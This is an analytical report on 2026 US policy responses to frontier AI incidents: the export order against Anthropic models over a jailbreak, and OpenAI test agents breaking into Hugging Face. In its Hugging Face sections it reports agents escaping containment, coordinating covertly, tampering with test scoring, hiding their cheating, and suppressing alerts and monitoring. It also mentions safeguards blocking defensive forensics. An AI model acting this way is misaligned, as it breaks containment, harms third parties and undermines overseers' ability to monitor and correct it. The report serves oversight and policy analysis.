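The Lawfare article expresses more doubt about the long run. It cites American controls on advanced chips, which did not stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, downloadable Chinese models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Those figures reflect price and convenience more than capability, so they are weak evidence that the chip controls backfired. The stronger point is that a foreign customer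 who cannot rely on an American model can already download a Chinese one.

### Licensing without a statute

When Trump signed the June order, Ball predicted that its voluntary scheme would work as compulsory licensing. On 26 June, after the Anthropic letter and the limits on GPT-5.6, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that his prediction had come true. The Center for American Progress, on the political left, reached the same conclusion. Kessler gave them further support in July. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

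A licensing system needs an official who can approve or block a product before it goes on sale, and a penalty for selling without permission. By July the United States had something close to both. OpenAI waited for approval, and the Anthropic letter showed what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. The arrangement lacked the usual protections for applicants, such as published criteria, deadlines for a decision and a way to appeal. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the administration treated these two companies in June and July. It is less certain that the term fits the August framework, because outsiders cannot read it.

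Anthropic objected most to the missing criteria. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every developer would have to stop releasing new ones, since all their safeguards have similar weaknesses. It proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first two. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to draft the scheme. It would give officials a standard to measure against, but the companies it applies to would have written it.

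The secrecy could also let a president use approval to reward friends. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. In one, the White House names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. In the other, it delays one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. If either happened under an unpublished framework, outsiders would struggle to find out.

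Members of both parties complained about the method at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more security. He was defending one of the most intrusive actions any government had taken against an AI company, so he seems to have objected to written rules more than to government control.

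Much of this dispute is therefore about procedure. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside testing and with protections against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a chance for Congress to overrule the president.

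### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The suspicion that the June order was a punishment comes from an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day later.

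Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Rozenshtein, who found the export order plausible, called the designation legally dubious. In August the Center for American Progress said the administration was still fighting for it in federal court. The designation also fit poorly with the government's own behaviour, because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos. In late June parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

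Some evidence from June suggests the export order was retaliation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the bad relationship between the government and the company made it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a disliked company.

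Other evidence suggests that the order was not meant to punish Anthropic. The complaint came from one of the company's largest investors, not from the Pentagon. The controls ended after 18 days, which would be a short time if the administration wanted to ruin the company. Two weeks after the letter, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its own model, although OpenAI had much better relations with the government.

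The comparison with OpenAI makes pure retaliation unlikely, but it does not rule out bias against Anthropic, which received a legal order when OpenAI received only a request. Officials may have issued the order because Anthropic had already refused a request, or because they were quicker to compel a company they disliked. The published facts fit both explanations, and Commerce could have made it easier to choose between them by explaining what it had found.

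On 2 September, Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he told an interviewer, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side."

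## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. No federal agency announced an order comparable to the Commerce Department's a month earlier, which took two Anthropic models offline because of what foreign users might do with them. Members of Congress sent letters and held a hearing, Alabama and California opened investigations, and California sued. OpenAI made most of the practical changes itself.

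### How the two companies found out

The agents were taking an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, accounted for about 5 per cent of it.

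The agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, copied four private collections of source code and took login details for internal systems, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face found that they had also opened five customer datasets, but that its other public models and datasets were unaffected (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). They also got into accounts on four other online services.

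Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside the company's network, where agents were still breaking into research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken those same details. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its models' role on 21 July and called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

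Reuters then reported that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but would not name any, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report supports the main point by dating the discovery to 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended and at least four days after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. If Hugging Face had been worse at detecting intruders, OpenAI might have taken even longer to learn what its agents had done.

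Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so its staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Security specialists had complained of a similar problem in June, when the export order took Anthropic's models away from defenders.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. They spent six days at the company, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

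METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for the test. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used a shared message board that one agent had set up without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of the first message they had found a way to get the answers, but they worried that the automatic scoring system would reject answers obtained this way. Greenblatt (2026) reported that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details that the group could share. The agents put a lot of effort into hiding their cheating from the scoring system,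 but they rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

Their worry was mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore could not have improved anyone's score. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Others had doubts but went ahead after another agent gave them permission it had no authority to give.

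The motive matters for policy because the usual deterrents are designed for attackers who want money, secrets or damage, and who fear punishment. These agents seriously harmed a company's security to get a test result. Better training might therefore remove the behaviour more reliably than tougher hacking laws, although laws could still give developers a reason to invest in that training.

The outside researchers took no payment from OpenAI and wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But the agreed scope was narrow. Nearly all their data covered 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They did not assess the company's safeguards, how far the break-in went, or whether the planned remedies would work.

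### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same kind of hacking test. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Agents had taken control of an internal service on 26 June, and they used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

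The company says the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Similarly, after the 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, an engineer's warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In both cases, someone inside the organisation had seen the problem, but nobody made sure that the people who could act on it knew.

Training may also have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes earned rewards in training after exploiting parts of their environment they were not supposed to use. The test itself made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and no approved way to give up had a reason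 to keep looking for other ways to complete it.

### The FBI and the White House

The FBI declined to comment on the attack, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened a formal investigation. A prosecution would be difficult because criminal hacking laws generally depend on intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

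The White House mostly monitored the incident. The president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was following it, an official said in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). When reporters asked Trump about controls on AI the following week, he said he knew many of the people in the industry and added, "I don’t want to restrict them", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*. Altman was in Washington at about the same time to push for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported.

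OpenAI admitted its models' role less than two weeks before the administration's voluntary framework on frontier models was due, so officials could have used the framework to respond to the attack. The final version contained no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials presented it to companies at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely largely on memory. That month the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the June executive order tried to avoid being "regulatory in nature", CyberScoop (2026) reported.

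The administration had acted far more forcefully against Anthropic in June, over a safeguard failure that had harmed nobody. Part of the difference may be practical. The export controls Commerce used in June can cut off a model's users, but the research model behind most of the attack had no customers, and OpenAI had stopped all work with it by 25 July. That does not explain why the administration did not open a public inquiry, or at least publish what OpenAI had told it.

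### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress asked for more than the White House did, but mostly in letters. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing because they were worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened.

In a letter to the administration dated 4 August and published by Senator Warner's office (2026), a group of senators argued that the government "cannot be passive" as such abilities emerge. They also criticised the June order against Anthropic for its process and lack of transparency. The two complaints are consistent because the senators wanted a steady policy for all American models and thought erratic rules would drive customers to Chinese ones.

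Trump showed little interest in new laws. On 7 August he complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). By then Congress had several bills to consider, including an AI Kill Switch Act that two House members proposed within days of OpenAI's admission, according to Representative Ted Lieu's office.

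OpenAI answered some letters by pointing to what it had already published. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had asked for the agents' logs. On 31 August the company referred him to its blog post, technical report and conference presentation, and to the outside researchers' work. Casar called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs.

The letters then became more hostile. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman about new evidence that agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another. Blumenthal (2026) also objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit. A day later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes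 OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing the company's models.

ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked this activity partly to the resignation that week of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

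### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to attend, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. A subpoena would have obliged him to attend. Without Altman, senators heard about the attack mainly from Painter, who had to rely on an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to and whose scope it had helped to set.

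Several witnesses wanted more independent scrutiny. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, asked for outside evaluations throughout a model's development, not only before release. An evaluation just before release would have missed the Hugging Face attack, since the model responsible was never going to be released. Hobbhahn also asked for stronger monitoring and wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people.

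Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted Congress to consider strict liability for cases in which AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage whether or not it was careless, a principle Hawley summarized as "if you break it, you pay for it." Ohm said existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might already apply to OpenAI, but relying on them would produce years of confusing court decisions.

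Ohm's proposal might not have helped Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody, so strict liability would apply only if lawmakers counted an AI platform as critical infrastructure. A broader rule would cover more near misses, but it could make companies less willing to disclose them.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, made a more modest request. He asked Congress to update the laws on sharing information about cyberattacks and to give companies a clearer federal contact during an attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned about companies putting AI in charge of building more AI with less human supervision. The senators disagreed about whether stricter rules would help China, and the hearing ended with several proposals but no agreed bill.

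Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that officials did not know how many such incidents had happened, because companies might never report many of them. OpenAI had given the senators a new example days earlier.

### The government websites and the October letter

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also been active on US government websites. CBS News' headline, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), is firmer than DiMolfetta's, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026). Reaching data on a public website can be much less serious than breaking into an internal system, so the disclosure alone does not show that agents penetrated secure government networks. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems by accident.

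OpenAI disclosed these intrusions two months after admitting the Hugging Face attack and a month after publishing its technical report. The timing is more troubling than the little that is known about the intrusions, because federal officials would presumably want to know immediately if a company's agents had reached government systems, whatever the agents had done there.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote the October letter that asked for safety standards and independent testing. They sent it to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Earlier letters mostly demanded answers from OpenAI, but this one asked the executive branch to make policy. Both senators have some influence over that policy, since Cantwell is the senior Democrat on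 the commerce committee and Rounds chairs the armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

### The investigations and lawsuits

State officials could go further because they already had consumer protection laws and the power to enforce them. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation on 24 August, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama was one of 15 states that had written to OpenAI a few weeks earlier. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when the company had only been testing it internally. If the office described the group's position accurately, the group got at least one fact wrong.

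A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. The group asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", though it acknowledged that the attack was serious.

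California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His two main claims were that OpenAI had broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct was a public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

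Xinhua reported that California alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, yet had told the public about only 27 of these cases. This is probably the most damaging allegation, because it concerns what the company told the public as well as what its agents did. The Cantwell and Rounds letter cited tens of thousands of incidents, far more than 80, probably because it used a broader count that also covered Anthropic and included any unexpected behaviour.

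OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Other companies' failures are a weak defence against a charge of misleading the public, but they matter for the nuisance claim, because if every developer has the same problem, a court order against one would leave most of the danger in place.

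The fines in the suit could be trivial. California asked for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the judge counted each person OpenAI misled. Bonta also asked the court to take any profits the company made from the alleged violations and to order it to change its practices, which could affect OpenAI much more than the fines.

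### What was binding by early December

Apart from duties that already existed in state law, very little of the official response had forced OpenAI to do anything.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | 1 August | Voluntary |
| Letters from members of Congress to OpenAI | 31 July to 10 September | Requests |
| Alabama's investigation | Opened 24 August | Could lead to legal action |
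| Private lawsuit | 29 September | Asks for a court order |
| California's subpoena | 30 September | Binding demand for information |
| Altman's invitation to the Senate hearing | 30 September | Declined |
| Cantwell and Rounds letter | October | Request to the White House |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Asks for court orders and penalties |

California's subpoena was the clearest use of legal compulsion. OpenAI also has to defend itself in court, which can be expensive and can make internal documents public, but a lawsuit changes what a company may do only if a judge rules against it or it settles. The federal government had more technical expertise than any state but used less of its legal power.

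### What OpenAI did itself

OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood, and also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack. On 26 August it published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. This was more candid than most companies are after a security failure. Colonial Pipeline, for example, never contacted CISA after it was attacked.

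The company also slowed some of its research. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Some work was slowly resuming by late August, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI promised, or had already begun, several lasting changes:

- **Isolation.** It is separating risky tests more strictly from the internet and from its other systems.
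- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors must read models' written reasoning during training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had such monitors before the attack but was not running them on this test.
- **Authority to stop.** After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it.
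- **Training.** It is rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents.

These changes address the failures that OpenAI described, and the rule on pausing might have ended the test in June. But OpenAI can relax any of them when they become inconvenient. The slowdown also did not keep a more capable model off the market for long. By 9 September, OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk.

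Outsiders could not readily check the remedies either. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a thorough investigation would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The six-day review had only some of this access. In the nuclear industry, inspectors from INPO return to each plant every two years, and an insurer and a regulator give their findings weight. Nobody has that role at OpenAI, although a safety committee of its foundation's board oversees the work.

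### Whether ordinary security can contain such agents

Some security specialists think established controls can manage agents like these if companies use them. Gaudette told the Senate that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", and was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial equipment. He said the AI-assisted attack on the Mexican water utility failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

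Much of the Hugging Face attack fits this view. The agents relied partly on login details that people had left exposed online. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems under the setup it uses for ChatGPT customers than in the test. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

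That last estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. The agents also found several previously unknown software flaws, and basic precautions cannot rule out such flaws. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

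Monitoring may also become less reliable. Hobbhahn told senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and other text that people could not fully understand, and that nobody had a dependable solution. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

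Established controls would probably have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI had monitors it was not using and had ignored or misread several alerts. It is much less clear that these controls would stop a more capable model whose reasoning people cannot read. Many of its potential targets are also worse prepared than Hugging Face. Gaudette said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

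## Reporting duties, shutdown powers and emergency plans for AI

When OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, no federal AI law required it to tell the US government, and no agency had clear authority to shut down a rogue model. California and the European Union already required AI companies to report certain incidents, but legislators had written those rules mainly with deaths, injuries and disasters in mind, and the agents hadn't hurt anyone.

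### Who has to report, and how soon

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the US standards body NIST distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Before the new laws took effect, companies decided for themselves what to report. In its survey *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found no information on any framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had promised only to notify a US government body when a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level.

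| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers of such models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
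| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and the other after the developer loses control of the model. A third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth could cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception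 during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The California law covers unreleased models. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. New York's legislators rewrote their law in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act.

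Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) say in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that governments are converging on written plans in which developers set out how they will manage the gravest risks. They recommend that China require such plans too. Governments agree less on incident reporting. A company could have three days to report an event in New York and fifteen in California.

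### The ten practices of October 2026

Federal agencies responded to the summer's escapes by issuing advice on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST's AI testing centre, CISA and a new "Super Intelligence Security Center" at the NSA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
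|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check the monitors and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

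The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. The definition covers testing as well as ordinary use, and it doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. It excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. This is much broader than California's definition, and it would have covered OpenAI's discovery in late May that agents had reached the internet without permission.

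Several of the detailed recommendations apply to what went wrong in July. Companies should limit communication between agents to intended channels, restrict network access to a list of approved addresses, and build ways to terminate agents quickly. They should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" security flaws. They should also run drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

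The agencies advise against relying only on other AI systems to monitor AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). METR's president had told Congress that frontier companies did this because people cannot read so much data. The agencies also want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, and outside auditors to examine the controls. Critics had complained that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on a few small research groups for such audits when established cybersecurity firms were available.

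In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) says the document leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies included a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but they wrote mainly for developers, and Hugging Face's first problem was that it did not know which developer to call. A victim in that position needs a public authority that can ask every frontier company whether its agents are responsible, which no voluntary practice for developers can provide.

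### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. News reports treated the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had admitted two days earlier. The published draft is date-stamped 13 July, so the sponsors had a text ready before the public knew about the attack. This fits Kingdon's idea that policy solutions can exist before the problems they are attached to.

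The bill applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, the maker of a model released in 2026 would escape the rules until 2027, because that model earned nothing in 2025. By then a newer model would probably have replaced it. CISA, which would run the scheme for the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update these definitions within 90 days, so it might be able to close this loophole.

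**Shutdown capability.** Also within 90 days, CISA would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The agency would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a model, disable one of its abilities, or move dependent services to an earlier version.

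Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents are sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, a "loss-of-control scenario", and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" would not count.

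**Emergency orders.** The homeland security secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred, so a dangerous ability alone would not be enough. This power would probably not have covered the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, which concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users about the order and confirm that it had complied. The homeland security department would check that the company had complied and report to Congress on why the department had acted.

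**Review.** A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

After giving a company notice and a chance for a hearing, the department could fine it up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that corrected a trivial or technical violation within 30 days would not face a fine.

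Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, as saying that no law guarantees that developers can shut their models down. That is the best argument for the first half of the bill. Building a switch costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it is only useful if a company builds it before an emergency.

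### Errors, abuse and copies beyond reach

The second half of the bill, the power to give orders, carries more risk. Officials could shut down a model over a false alarm, or over a real incident that a smaller measure would have stopped. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for up to 18 days in June, and the damage would be greater if hospitals or utilities depended on a model that was shut down. The bill requires CISA to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the emergency clause requires only that an order be proportionate. CISA had also lost many of its staff, so it might struggle to judge technical evidence in the few days that matter.

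An administration could also use the shutdown power against a company it disliked. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, says the "catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The bill has better protections than the June letter to Anthropic did, since it requires an incident and a report to Congress and names a route to court. But its definition of loss of control weakens them, because a model meets it whenever it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm follows. A programming agent that rewrites a test to make its own faulty code pass would arguably qualify, and frontier models have often done such things. An official looking for a pretext could therefore find one at almost any large developer. Congress could fix this by adding a minimum level of harm or danger to the definition.

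A company also cannot shut down copies of its model that it does not control. Anyone can run an open model on their own computers, and a stolen or escaped copy of a closed model would be just as hard to recall. In an August interview that his office posted as *AI kill switch bill* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu replied in effect that closed models were the urgent problem, because they were "already doing" unauthorised hacks. That is a fair answer for what happened in July, when the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers and the company could have stopped them, but it will become weaker if open models gain the same abilities. Agents could also interfere with the shutdown switch, as some of OpenAI's agents reportedly did with the company's internal monitoring.

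These objections are stronger against the emergency orders than against the duty to build a switch. Even a switch that works only on the developer's own computers would have stopped the July attack if someone had decided to use it.

### What Congress had done by December

Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, and he wanted the bill passed before the session ended. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January, when his party will have the majority.

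The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also introduced on 23 July, is more about supervision than emergencies. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, but no revised text had followed. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

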